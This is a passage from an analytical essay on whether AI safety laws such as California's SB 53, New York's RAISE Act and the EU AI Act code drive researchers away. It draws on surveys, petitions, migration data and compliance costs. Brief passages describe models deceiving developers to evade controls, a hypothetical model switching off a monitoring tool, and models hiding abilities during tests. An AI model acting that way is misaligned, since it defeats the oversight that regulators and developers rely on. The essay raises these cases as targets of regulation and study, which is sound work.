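More recent surveys each cover a small part of the question. On entry deterrence, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. The team recruited them through departments, professors and Reddit forums, so the survey has no meaningful response rate. Respondents ranked what mattered to them, with 1 as the most important. Pay came first with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional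 development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Ethical concerns came last of the six named factors, at 5.01.

Few of these students will do safety research, and the ones who do are probably unusual. But if ordinary graduates choose mainly on pay and career prospects, a safety law would influence them mostly through how many safety jobs it creates and how well those jobs pay. The paperwork it requires is unlikely to affect their choice much, because they have never seen it.

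*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports what about 250 AI researchers thought governments should do about AI that might have experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average support for passing regulation now was −0.09, against 0.81 among the public. They rejected the idea of never regulating much more firmly, at −1.17. Their answers on regulating now had a standard deviation of 1.35, so many were clearly for or against it despite the near-zero average. We can't infer from these answers what they think of requiring tests for dangerous models, which is a different subject.

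*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI professionals. Most of the safety researchers among them wanted humanity to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual task) "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided. This fits Belrose's premise that safety researchers are more cautious than their colleagues, but only 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers.

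Support for safety research was already broad before these surveys. In the 2019 survey, 68% of the conference authors wanted it given higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Zhang and colleagues warn that they changed the definition of safety research between the two surveys, which may account for some of the rise.

People can want more safety work done without being willing to do it themselves, and there is one small test of that willingness. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) reports the results of approaching 97 consultancies with machine-learning skills about a work trial for technical AI safety. Twenty applied, eight were invited, and five of those did well enough to earn at least a conditional recommendation. Applying takes effort, so this is better evidence of willingness than a survey answer. But the applicants were firms that sell their time to clients,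 and they may have cared more about the contract than the subject.

### Petitions by company staff

Staff at the frontier developers signed two large petitions in 2026. The first, in February, urged Google and OpenAI to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the organisers verified signatures but let people stay anonymous. More than 160 Google employees had signed by then, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total for both companies at nearly a thousand.

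The other petition bears more directly on regulation. On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In the text, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers argue that society may need more time to deal with the risks, but that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

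The petition is good evidence that some of the most senior people in the industry don't regard government involvement in AI safety as a reason to leave. Its many signatures also count against the claim that frontier researchers as a group are hostile to it. But the signers asked for an option to slow down. They did not endorse a specific duty to test or report, and nobody asked them how they would feel about doing the paperwork, which a researcher can hate while supporting the rule as a citizen.

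The signers are also not a sample of AI researchers. A copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier* contains 1,134 signatures from the day of publication. Of these, 533 (47%) are from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The list includes recruiters, sales staff and a network engineer, and 267 people signed anonymously, so it doesn't show how many signers do safety research.

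A petition records only the people who signed. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and 400 sign. If every signature is sincere, the share of staff who agree is somewhere between 10% and 100%. The other 3,600 may disagree, or they may have missed the email, disliked one sentence, or worried about their next promotion. Some signatures may also be insincere. According to thezvi, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and an employee who saw the chief executive's name near the top might have signed to avoid explaining a refusal.

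Counting signatures also favours whichever cause has the better organisers. Just before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, another open letter defended open-weight models. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic did not sign that letter and published its own position three days later. People could cite the open-weight letter to show that the industry fears restrictions, or "Pacing the Frontier" to show that it welcomes them.

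People have read too much into a petition before. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that recognises objects in images, and journalists wrote of a rift between Silicon Valley and the military. Two years later Aiken and colleagues found that most respondents to their survey were neutral or positive about Pentagon work. The survey shows that thousands of people at one company can sign a protest while others in the industry hold quite different views. It doesn't prove that the petition was unrepresentative, because the response rate was very low and people who dislike the Pentagon may have been less inclined to answer.

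### The question nobody asked

None of the published questions from the surveys of 2019 and 2020 asks how a safety rule, or the work of complying with one, would affect where people work. The list of possible problems for AI research in the 2019 conference survey covers money, visas, start-ups, a shortage of top researchers and the political climate. Regulation is absent. The nine job factors in the survey of doctoral graduates don't include it either. (CSET offers the full questionnaire for that survey only on request. The conference survey also had a section on employment preferences, which the published papers leave out.)

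A few survey items could indirectly capture views on AI regulation. The two-thirds of respondents who ticked "political climate" may have had AI law in mind, but in 2019 they could equally have been thinking of Brexit or Donald Trump, and they gave no reason. Respondents could also have written "too much regulation" under "other", though few would think of it without a prompt.

The best question on compliance is in the ethics survey by Zhang and colleagues. It describes "pre-publication review", in which the lead and senior authors spend at least an hour discussing whether to publish all of a potentially harmful piece of research. Respondents had to consider what this would require, including researchers' time, and 59% agreed that research institutions should do it. So most of these researchers would accept some safety procedure even if it took up some time. But an hour per paper is a very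 small burden, the review would be a norm or policy of their own institution, and researchers who agree that institutions should do this wouldn't necessarily take a job at one that does.

In the survey on Pentagon work, many respondents chose "paperwork and reporting requirements" as a downside of a defence project, though the most common choice was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work. Respondents could choose as many downsides as they liked, so we can't tell whether paperwork would have led any of them to turn a project down.

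These surveys didn't include regulation in their lists of factors, so its absence from the results isn't evidence that it doesn't matter to researchers. For the same reason, the finding that 91% want good professional opportunities isn't evidence that regulation drives talent away.

### What people say and what they do

Even a survey with the right question would measure stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose. These differ from revealed preferences, which are what people's actual choices show they value, because people can give a noble answer without having to act on it, they predict their own behaviour badly, and they don't have to deal with a mortgage or a spouse's job when a move is hypothetical.

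The student survey shows the gap most clearly because Abdalla and colleagues compared each person's concerns with the companies they had applied to. About 65% had applied to at least one of five big technology companies. When students had applied to a company with a record of a practice they had voiced concern about, the survey showed them examples. Only 55% of these students said afterwards that they were less likely to apply. About a fifth of those who stood by their choice said pay and prestige outweighed their ethical concerns.

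The doctoral graduates appeared to differ in the same direction. Aiken and colleagues found that social impact mattered less in their past decisions than in their ratings of what makes a job attractive. The survey format may explain some of this difference, because people rated every factor separately for the attractive job but could choose at most five for the past decision, so a factor that ranked sixth in that decision would not be recorded.

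Project Maven is a rough check on whether people who threaten to resign do so. In the 2019 survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer took on autonomous weapons. When Google took on Maven, thousands signed the letter but only "several" resigned, according to Aiken, Kagan and Page. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and Google dropped the contract, which removed the reason to resign. Still, if 31% of safety researchers threatened in a survey to leave over a new law, far fewer would probably leave.

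Revealed preference is also limited as evidence, because a choice shows only what someone preferred among the options they had. A researcher who stays at a regulated company may be content with the rules, or may have a visa that ties them to the employer. Moves and salaries therefore need as much interpretation as survey answers.

### A question that would put a price on compliance

A better survey would ask people to choose between jobs that differ in both pay and compliance work. Researchers call this a conjoint or discrete-choice experiment. It aims to estimate a compensating differential, the extra pay a worker needs to accept an unpleasant feature of a job. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommended such an experiment as a check on their own results.

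*You have offers for two safety research jobs. Each is 40 hours a week, and they differ only in the ways shown. Which would you take?*

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly pay | $400,000 | $430,000 |
| Hours a week on your own research | 38 | 34 |
| Hours a week on safety compliance paperwork | 2 | 6 |
| Who requires the paperwork | Company policy | State law |

*You may also answer "neither: I would leave safety research".*

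Each person would see perhaps eight such pairs, with pay, hours and the source of the requirement varied at random. The last row is varied separately because people may dislike the paperwork, the law, or both. The third answer is meant to identify people who would leave the field, and a version for students could use it to measure how much the requirement deters them from entering.

The analyst then finds the weights that best predict the choices between the two jobs. With invented results, the value $V$ of a job might be

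$$V = 0.02\,s - 0.15\,h + 0.1\,L,$$

where $s$ is yearly pay in thousands of dollars, $h$ is weekly hours of compliance paperwork, and $L$ is 1 if the law requires it and 0 otherwise. In the standard logit model, the probability that someone who takes one of the two jobs chooses B is

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_B - V_A)}}.$$

Here $V_A = 7.7$ and $V_B = 7.8$, so about 52% would choose Job B. The price of compliance is one weight divided by the other. An extra hour a week lowers the value of a job by 0.15, and $1,000 a year raises it by 0.02, so the researcher needs 0.15 / 0.02 = 7.5 thousand dollars more a year, or $7,500, to make up for that hour. Making up for four extra hours would take $30,000 a year.

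In this example, the weight on the law itself is positive. Researchers would give up $5,000 a year to work where safety procedures are legally binding, perhaps because a company can't quietly drop them. A law that added less than 40 minutes of paperwork a week would then make the job more attractive. If the weight were negative, the law would make the job less attractive even if it added no work. Nobody knows whether the real weight is positive or negative.

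An average price could hide large differences between researchers, though. If half don't mind the paperwork and the other half want $15,000 for each weekly hour of it, the average might be about $7,500, but most of those who leave would come from the second half. The survey should report how much the price varies, and whether it is higher for safety researchers than for capabilities researchers at the same companies.

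The answers would still be hypothetical. To test whether they predict behavior, the survey team could record where respondents work a year or two later, as Zwetsloot and colleagues also suggested, and check whether the people whose answers showed the strongest aversion to compliance were the most likely to leave companies where the compliance burden had grown. Because the field is so small, this follow-up would detect only a strong relationship. The choice questions need fewer people because each respondent makes several choices and the survey team decides how much the options differ.

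## Where AI researchers have gone, and what drew them

Economists have followed tens of thousands of AI researchers from job to job. Nearly all of the moves took place before any AI safety law applied, so these studies can't directly show the effect of such a law. They do show where researchers were already moving and the strength of the forces a law would compete with.

### From universities to large companies

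In the payroll records that Akcigit and colleagues studied, the share of US AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, so a safety researcher who left Berkeley for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute would count as moving to industry, just like one who left for Google.

Between 2001 and 2021, industry pay pulled far ahead among the highest earners. The table gives yearly earnings in 2015 dollars. One researcher in a hundred earned more than the 99th percentile, and one in ten earned more than the 90th.

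| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, 99th percentile | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Universities, 99th percentile | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, 90th percentile | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Universities, 90th percentile | $183,500 | $185,700 |

The gap at the 99th percentile grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields it grew by only 75%. These figures exclude unexercised stock options, so they understate what people at a fast-growing start-up could expect. The data also end well before 2025, when Meta reportedly made nine-figure offers.

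Most researchers never get offers like that, but an ordinary move to industry also paid well. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left universities for industry with those who moved between universities, since people who change jobs tend to get a raise. Three years later, those who went to industry earned 63% more than the other group. For scientists in general, the premium was 23%.

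As the pay gap widened, more people left. The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in 2021, and among those under 40 it rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. After 2017 the growth among younger researchers came entirely from moves to companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. (Google dates from 1998, so part of that growth may only reflect Google crossing the age line. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count.)

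Other data also show AI workers gathering in a few companies. Li and colleagues studied AI workers who changed employers within the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia. In 2022 the top tenth of hiring firms took 73% of them, up from 56% in 2010. But the leading firms kept changing. In the network formed by these job moves, an average of 73% of the most central tenth of American firms kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the network for other workers. So if a company covered by a safety law loses ground in the competition for researchers, that is only weak evidence that the law is the cause.

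Researchers who switched employers were therefore moving towards some of the companies that safety laws now cover. If a law put researchers off, fewer might join those companies without any rise in the number leaving, and a count of exits alone would miss the effect.

The shift to industry, which safety laws did not cause, has also greatly reduced public research. Miserocchi and colleagues compared computer scientists who joined one of six big technology companies with others who took tenure-track university jobs. After five years, the first group published about 57% fewer papers a year relative to the second. The economists estimate that these moves reduce the number of AI papers published by some 1,050 a year, though they warn that this figure is too high if people published more than usual to get hired. Papers on computer security were among those that fell most. Those who joined the companies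 became relatively more likely to write highly cited AI papers, so the loss was greater in the number of papers than in their influence.

### What one accepted paper does to a career

A rising pay gap and rising exits don't prove that companies drew researchers away. Perhaps universities became worse places to work, or people who had always wanted an industry job began to choose AI. Miserocchi and colleagues tried to separate the pull of employers from such explanations.

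The study began with about 150,000 computer scientists who had published at leading conferences. Among people with doctorates, the share working at one of six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) three years after graduation rose from 5% for the class of 2005 to 11% for the class of 2020. The share in tenure-track jobs fell from 26% to 15%. Researchers with more AI papers were more likely to join the six companies. But they may also be more talented or more interested in such jobs, so this pattern alone can't show how publishing an AI paper affects a researcher's chance of joining.

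The economists therefore turned to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its referees' scores even for papers it rejects. Referees rate each paper from 1 to 10, and an editor decides whether to accept it. Most papers averaging above 6.5 get in, and most below 5 are rejected. In between, much depends on which editor the paper gets. When another leading conference, NeurIPS, had some papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second editor rejected 60% of those that the first had accepted.

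Suppose two doctoral students each submit a paper with an average review score of 5.8, and only the first student's paper is accepted, because its editor is sympathetic. If the first student is at Google three years later and the second isn't, the acceptance is a plausible reason, because the two differed little beforehand. One pair is too little evidence, but the economists could compare thousands of accepted and rejected authors, after weighting the rejected ones to resemble the accepted ones.

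Among authors who did not already work for one of the six companies, acceptance raised the chance of moving to one by about 3 percentage points in the first year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. (The paper's abstract rounds these yearly estimates to 2–6 points.) The average over the whole period was 4.4 points. Without the weighting it was 2.4 points, which is still about half the rate at which rejected authors moved. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, at 9.4 points in the third year. For established academics it was only about 2 points.

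The two groups had similar trends before the decision, and two other checks also support a causal reading. Accepted authors were no more likely than rejected ones to list a full-time job on their online profiles, so they don't seem to have updated those profiles more often. The economists also looked at companies that sponsor the conference and recruit there. Acceptance made young authors slightly more likely to join a smaller company that sponsored the conference that year, but not one that sponsored it only the year before or after. If accepted authors were simply more employable, they should have been more likely to join both kinds of company.

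The design can't rule out unrecorded differences. Even after weighting, the accepted papers had average scores 0.38 points higher, and an editor may have noticed a promising idea that the scores missed. The study also doesn't show what attracted students to the companies, such as money, computing power or colleagues. And because the list of top companies omits OpenAI and Anthropic, students who joined either one are counted as having joined no top company.

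The results also differed by sex. Among students and postdocs, acceptance made men more likely to go to the six companies, while women became about 7 percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track job. An average over both groups would have hidden this difference. A safety law could similarly repel some researchers and attract others, and an average could hide that too.

### The 89% fall in moves to the United States

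The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. An opponent of AI laws could quote these figures as evidence that regulation drives researchers away.

The figure almost certainly doesn't count arrivals. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the report, prints it beside a chart of net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow can fall much more steeply than arrivals. In an invented example, 1,000 researchers arrive in a year and 700 leave, for a net gain of 300. If arrivals drop by 24% to 760 and departures don't change, the net gain drops by 80% to 60.

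In the chart, American net flow peaks at 324.6 in 2022 and falls to 26.0 in 2025, with both figures labelled as twelve-month averages. The 2025 figures for all 21 countries are multiples of one-twelfth (Canada's −7.08, for instance, is −85/12), as expected if they are averages of twelve monthly counts. The American figure for 2025 therefore means a net gain of about 26 people a month, or 312 in the year, compared with about 3,900 a year at the peak. The same source counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, so the net gain in 2025 was about 0.14% of that total.

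If the headline percentages refer to this series, an 89% fall to 26 implies a net flow of about 236 a month in 2017, and an 80% fall implies about 130 in 2024. The flow therefore rose after 2017, peaked in 2022 and then fell steeply, with about two-thirds of the drop from the peak occurring by 2024.

Stanford HAI also reports that arrivals and departures across borders are both declining. If American rules were driving researchers out, departures should be rising. However, both declines could come entirely from how the data firm Zeki compiled the figures. When someone hasn't updated an online profile, Zeki assumes that they still live where they last said they did. A researcher who moved from Bangalore to Seattle in September 2025 and hasn't mentioned it still counts as living in India. This hides recent moves in both directions, especially in the latest year, so some of the 80% fall may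 disappear as people update their profiles. Zeki also doesn't cover China, so the data are a poor guide to how many researchers have gone back there.

### Visas, research funding, pay and regulation

The timing rules out most simple explanations for the fall. Most of the decline took place between 2022 and 2024, when no American state had an AI safety law of this kind in force. The fight over SB 1047 began only in 2024 and concerned one state. The Trump administration's visa rules and research cuts date from 2025, so they can't explain the earlier decline either. The job market is a likelier cause. Revelio Labs' *From Silicon Valley to the Seine* (2026) finds that moves of technology workers between Europe and the United States have fallen in both directions since 2023. It lists the slump in American hiring after the pandemic boom among the probable reasons.

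The case for immigration policy as a cause is much stronger for 2025. Net migration to the United States, across all occupations, was close to zero or negative that year for the first time in at least half a century, according to Brookings Institution estimates reported by Fortune (2026). AI safety laws can't have kept away nurses and builders, and whatever did probably kept away some AI researchers too.

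Interface reports that arrivals of Indian students in the US fell by 46% in a year and arrivals of Chinese students by 26%. The US government ended visas for nationals of certain countries and proposed limits on student stays that would stop foreign graduates from using a programme that lets them work for up to three years after their degree. It also cut billions from science funding outside defence. These measures matter more for AI than for most fields, because people from abroad make up 67% of the top AI researchers at American institutions.

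The new H-1B visa fee was introduced in September 2025, so it could have affected only the last few months of that year. Students who didn't come in 2025 would mostly have started publishing later, so their absence doesn't yet show up in counts of authors and inventors.

Pay can't explain the fall, because American companies were raising their offers while fewer people came. India has long been the main source of AI researchers who move to America, and its net loss shrank to about 200 people in 2025. Interface puts the median software salary at about $131,000 in the United States and $12,000 in the Indian state of Karnataka. A gap that large didn't close in three years, so something else must have made it harder to move to America or easier to stay in India.

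Regulation may have deterred a few researchers, but the migration pattern can be explained without it. American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020. A chart of laws against migration would make regulation look responsible, but many of those laws deal with discrimination, misinformation or abuse, and federal policy became more permissive in 2025. A researcher in Delhi who is put off by California's incident-reporting rules could also work in Seattle instead.

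The national total puts a rough limit on the effect. Net flow fell from about 130 people a month in 2024 to 26 in 2025, a difference of about 1,250 over the year. If regulation had caused the whole fall, it would have reduced the country's pool of AI authors and inventors by about 0.6%. The true effect could be larger only if something else was bringing in more people at the same time. A 0.6% loss would be small for American AI, but losing that many people could be enormous for safety research, which has only about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide. The migration figures can rule out a general exodus but not the loss of a large share of safety researchers.

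### Did anyone leave Europe or California?

The European Union is a better place to look for evidence of relocation. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build, took effect in August 2025. If such rules drove researchers out, Europe should have started losing more of them to America then.

A few years ago Europe had a serious brain drain to the United States, drawn by America's universities and huge technology sector, according to a summary of Interface's 2024 research by EIT Deep Tech Talent, a European training programme. In its 2026 report, Interface found that more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than in the opposite direction, for the first time in the period it had studied. Revelio Labs found a similar but slight reversal among technology workers in general. *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, reports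 that English-speaking countries are losing ground as destinations for research talent while continental Europe is holding steady.

Interface's data are evidence against a large relocation effect, but weaker evidence than they appear. They end in September 2025, one month after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so they mostly show how people behaved when they knew the duties were coming. Visas may also have kept some Europeans from moving to America, and their number could exceed the number who left because of the Act.

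The Stanford data cover eight EU countries: Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Together, these countries had a net loss of 14 people in 2025, out of about 120,500 AI authors and inventors. Britain, which is outside the EU, had a net gain of 62. Arrivals could have hidden some departures, and late profile updates could have hidden others. But if the AI Act had started an exodus on the scale that opponents of SB 1047 predicted for California, the eight countries would probably have lost more than 14 people.

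Differences within the EU also suggest that the AI Act isn't the cause. France's count of AI researchers and engineers fell by 45% in the same year that Germany's rose by 65% and the Netherlands' by 87%, according to Science Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*. The three countries have the same AI law, so it can't explain why France's count fell while the other two rose. Migration can't explain most of the change either. In the Stanford data, France had a net gain of one person that year, and Germany had a net loss of 29. The two sources define AI workers differently, but if France had lost almost half its AI researchers to emigration, its net flow would hardly be close to zero. Most of the change probably comes from people who changed jobs or job titles at home, or from the way Interface's language model classified them.

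Companies have been quicker to threaten to leave over regulation than to do so. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. Anthropic announced new offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, three months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

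These openings show that the AI Act didn't make Europe intolerable for the two companies. They are much weaker evidence about safety researchers, because a company may open an office mainly to sell its products and hire its researchers elsewhere. Altman's threat was also conditional, and the final law may have been easier to comply with than the draft he had in mind, so his remark is better evidence of how companies bargain over a law than of what they do once it applies.

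The main migration data stop before California's SB 53 took effect. The newer trackers from Revelio Labs and BCG compare countries, so a move from San Francisco to Austin wouldn't show up in the comparisons above. Interface's snapshot provides a baseline for cities: in September 2025, San Francisco had 3.34 AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 inhabitants and Seattle had 2.81. If a later snapshot showed San Francisco well behind Seattle, that would be a reason to investigate further, but it wouldn't establish that safety researchers had left, because they are too small a part of either figure.

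### How large an effect could hide behind pay

Past changes in pay give a rough idea of how many researchers might move because of a modest compliance burden. Between 2001 and 2021, the gap between industry and university pay at the 90th percentile grew from $52,800 to $331,600, while the share of academics under 40 who left for industry each year rose from 3.1% to 6.6%. If the $278,800 increase in the gap caused the entire 3.5-point rise, each additional $100,000 in annual pay led about another 1.3% of academics under 40 to move to industry each year.

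Now suppose that a safety law adds four hours of paperwork a week, and that researchers dislike it as much as a pay cut of $30,000, the price in the earlier invented survey. At the same rate, the law would raise yearly exits by

$$3.5 \times \frac{30{,}000}{278{,}800} \approx 0.4 \text{ percentage points,}$$

or about two people in a group of 500. This is a crude estimate. Most young academics don't earn anything like the 90th percentile, and they also left for reasons other than money. Frontier developers pay so much more today that $30,000 may matter even less. On the other hand, someone who loses the part of the job they love might mind it far more than a pay cut.

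An effect of two people would be impossible to detect, but much larger ones could also go unnoticed. In a comparison of covered and uncovered companies, the measured effect is

$$\text{measured effect} = \text{effect of the law} + (b_{\text{covered}} - b_{\text{uncovered}}),$$

where $b$ is the change in each group's exit rate that comes from bidding for researchers. The two bidding terms probably don't cancel out, because the companies that these laws cover are also the ones that make the largest offers and receive the most raids on their staff.

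A single accepted paper raised moves to six companies by an average of 4.4 percentage points. A bidding war could easily have as large an effect. If covered companies raised pay to keep their staff, and this lowered their exit rate by 4.4 points relative to other companies, a law that drove out 4.4% of their safety researchers would appear to have no effect. If rivals instead lured away 4.4% of the staff, a harmless law would appear to have driven them out. With about 600 technical safety researchers worldwide, 4.4% is about 26 people, which would be a serious loss to the field. Studying more people would reduce chance variation but not this error.

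Higher pay can hide only some of a law's effect, however, because it can't prevent more departures than would otherwise have happened. If 15% of a company's safety researchers normally leave each year and 15% still leave after the law, the law can have driven out at most that 15%, and only if nobody left for any other reason. If a law drove out a third of the researchers, it would be obvious from the company's own staff list.

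## How much compliance work safety rules create, and who does it

Employment records can't show task diversion, because researchers who lose time to compliance keep their jobs. To judge how serious the diversion is, we need to know what tasks the rules create, who has to do them, and how much of the work companies were already doing voluntarily.

### The duties in California, New York and the EU

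California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) lists the September 2025 text as the latest version. The law covers any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties apply only to companies that also have yearly revenue above $500 million.

These large companies must publish a safety plan, follow it and review it at least once a year. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new or substantially modified model, the company must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally,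 normally every three months.

SB 53 lets each company choose the tests and danger thresholds in its safety plan. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the plan. The more tests a company promises, the more binding work it creates for its safety team, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague.

Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most incidents the law defines involve actual harm, such as deaths after someone steals a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

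SB 53 also protects whistleblowers among the staff who assess or manage these risks. Large companies must give them an anonymous way to report dangers and update them monthly on what the company has done about each report. An earlier draft would have required a yearly outside audit from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. She had objected that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53 but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and has no whistleblower section. Large developers must also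 file a statement every two years naming their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator can add reporting duties later, so the compliance burden could grow without a new law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). New York still opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law.

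The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

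Under the code, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. It also has less time to report incidents than it would in California. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadlines as two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. The company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as an earlier one or it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

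### Which tasks need a safety researcher

Neither state law specifies which employees must do the work, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on the skills each task requires.

| Task | California | New York | Who is likely to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and update the safety plan | Yearly review | Yearly review | Safety researchers set danger thresholds; managers, security staff and lawyers do most of the rest |
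| Test models and assess risks | As the company's plan specifies | As the company's plan specifies | Mostly safety researchers |
| Publish a report with each model | By the release date | By the release date | Researchers supply the results; lawyers check and redact |
| Summarise risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Safety researchers and managers |
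| Report critical incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Researchers or security staff investigate; lawyers file the report |
| Protect whistleblowers | Notices, anonymous channel, monthly updates | No such duty | Lawyers and managers |
| Register and pay fees | No such duty | Every two years | Lawyers and finance staff |

Testing is the compliance task most likely to take up researchers' time. The clearest example is the EU code, which requires companies to use the best available methods for finding out what a model can do. A model that can do a dangerous task may still fail a test of it because the prompt was poor or because the model hid its ability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some of the code's remedies, such as giving the model tools, more time to reason, or extra training on the task. This work requires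 technical rather than legal expertise, and the best methods may be out of date within months.

Lawyers and managers can do much of the rest, and some of it is already done for them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has released a template safety plan, based on the EU code, that any company can copy. A manager can fill in the sections on who is responsible for which risk, but the sections on building suitable tests and on whether safeguards work still need a researcher.

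Incident reports may take few hours over a year but come at inconvenient times. Suppose a model appears to have switched off a monitoring tool during ordinary use. Somebody has to work out whether it was deceiving its developer or had made a mistake, and researchers who study deception are best able to do that. In California they have 15 days. In New York they have 72 hours from when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so they would probably have to stop all their other work.

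Developers were already doing much of this work before the laws passed. The legislative findings in both SB 53 and the RAISE Act state that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety plans. Both laws also let a company publish the required information in its system card, the document that developers often release with a new model. So the extra burden is the difference between what a company does under the law and what it would have done without it. For a company that already tested thoroughly and published the results, that difference may be mainly legal checks and deadlines. It could be much larger for a company that did little testing, but such a company probably also has fewer safety researchers to divert. The difference could also grow over time if a company would have cut back on testing under competitive pressure and the law prevents it.

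### Does compliance cost 1% or much more?

In late 2025 Scott Alexander tried to put a price on rules like these, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started from two nonprofits that already test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, and estimated their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. He expected OpenAI's next big training run to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. At the lower figure, testing would add

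$$\frac{\$25\text{ million}}{\$25\text{ billion}} = 0.1\%$$

to the cost. Alexander then asked some people who worked at AI companies whether this seemed right. They told him that most of the cost would be in complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1%. He guessed that the next round of rules, such as outside audits and devices that report where AI chips are, might add another 1%. (Illinois has since passed an audit requirement.)

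Rohit Krishnan objected in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, that the estimate treats safety testing as separate from everything else a company does. He argued that in practice people have to wait for each other, and this "coordination friction" slows the whole organisation. His example was Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees (2.5%) worked in the legal department. Krishnan thought the strain on the business was far greater than that percentage suggests, but added that the department may well prevent enough harm to be worth it.

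Alexander replied in the comments that his factor of ten already covered complexity, personnel and delay, so adding friction would count it twice. Krishnan answered that he was happy to accept 1–2% as a reasonable insider's view of the extra cost, but that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he saw it as a limit on how fast an organisation can move.

Money can cover the cost of compliance work, but it can't always remove the delay. Suppose a team improves its model in eight-week cycles, and a rule adds two weeks of testing to the end of each one. If nobody can start on the next version until the tests are finished, the team completes 5.2 cycles a year instead of 6.5, a 20% loss no matter how little the testers cost. If the team can start the next version while the tests run, it loses almost nothing.

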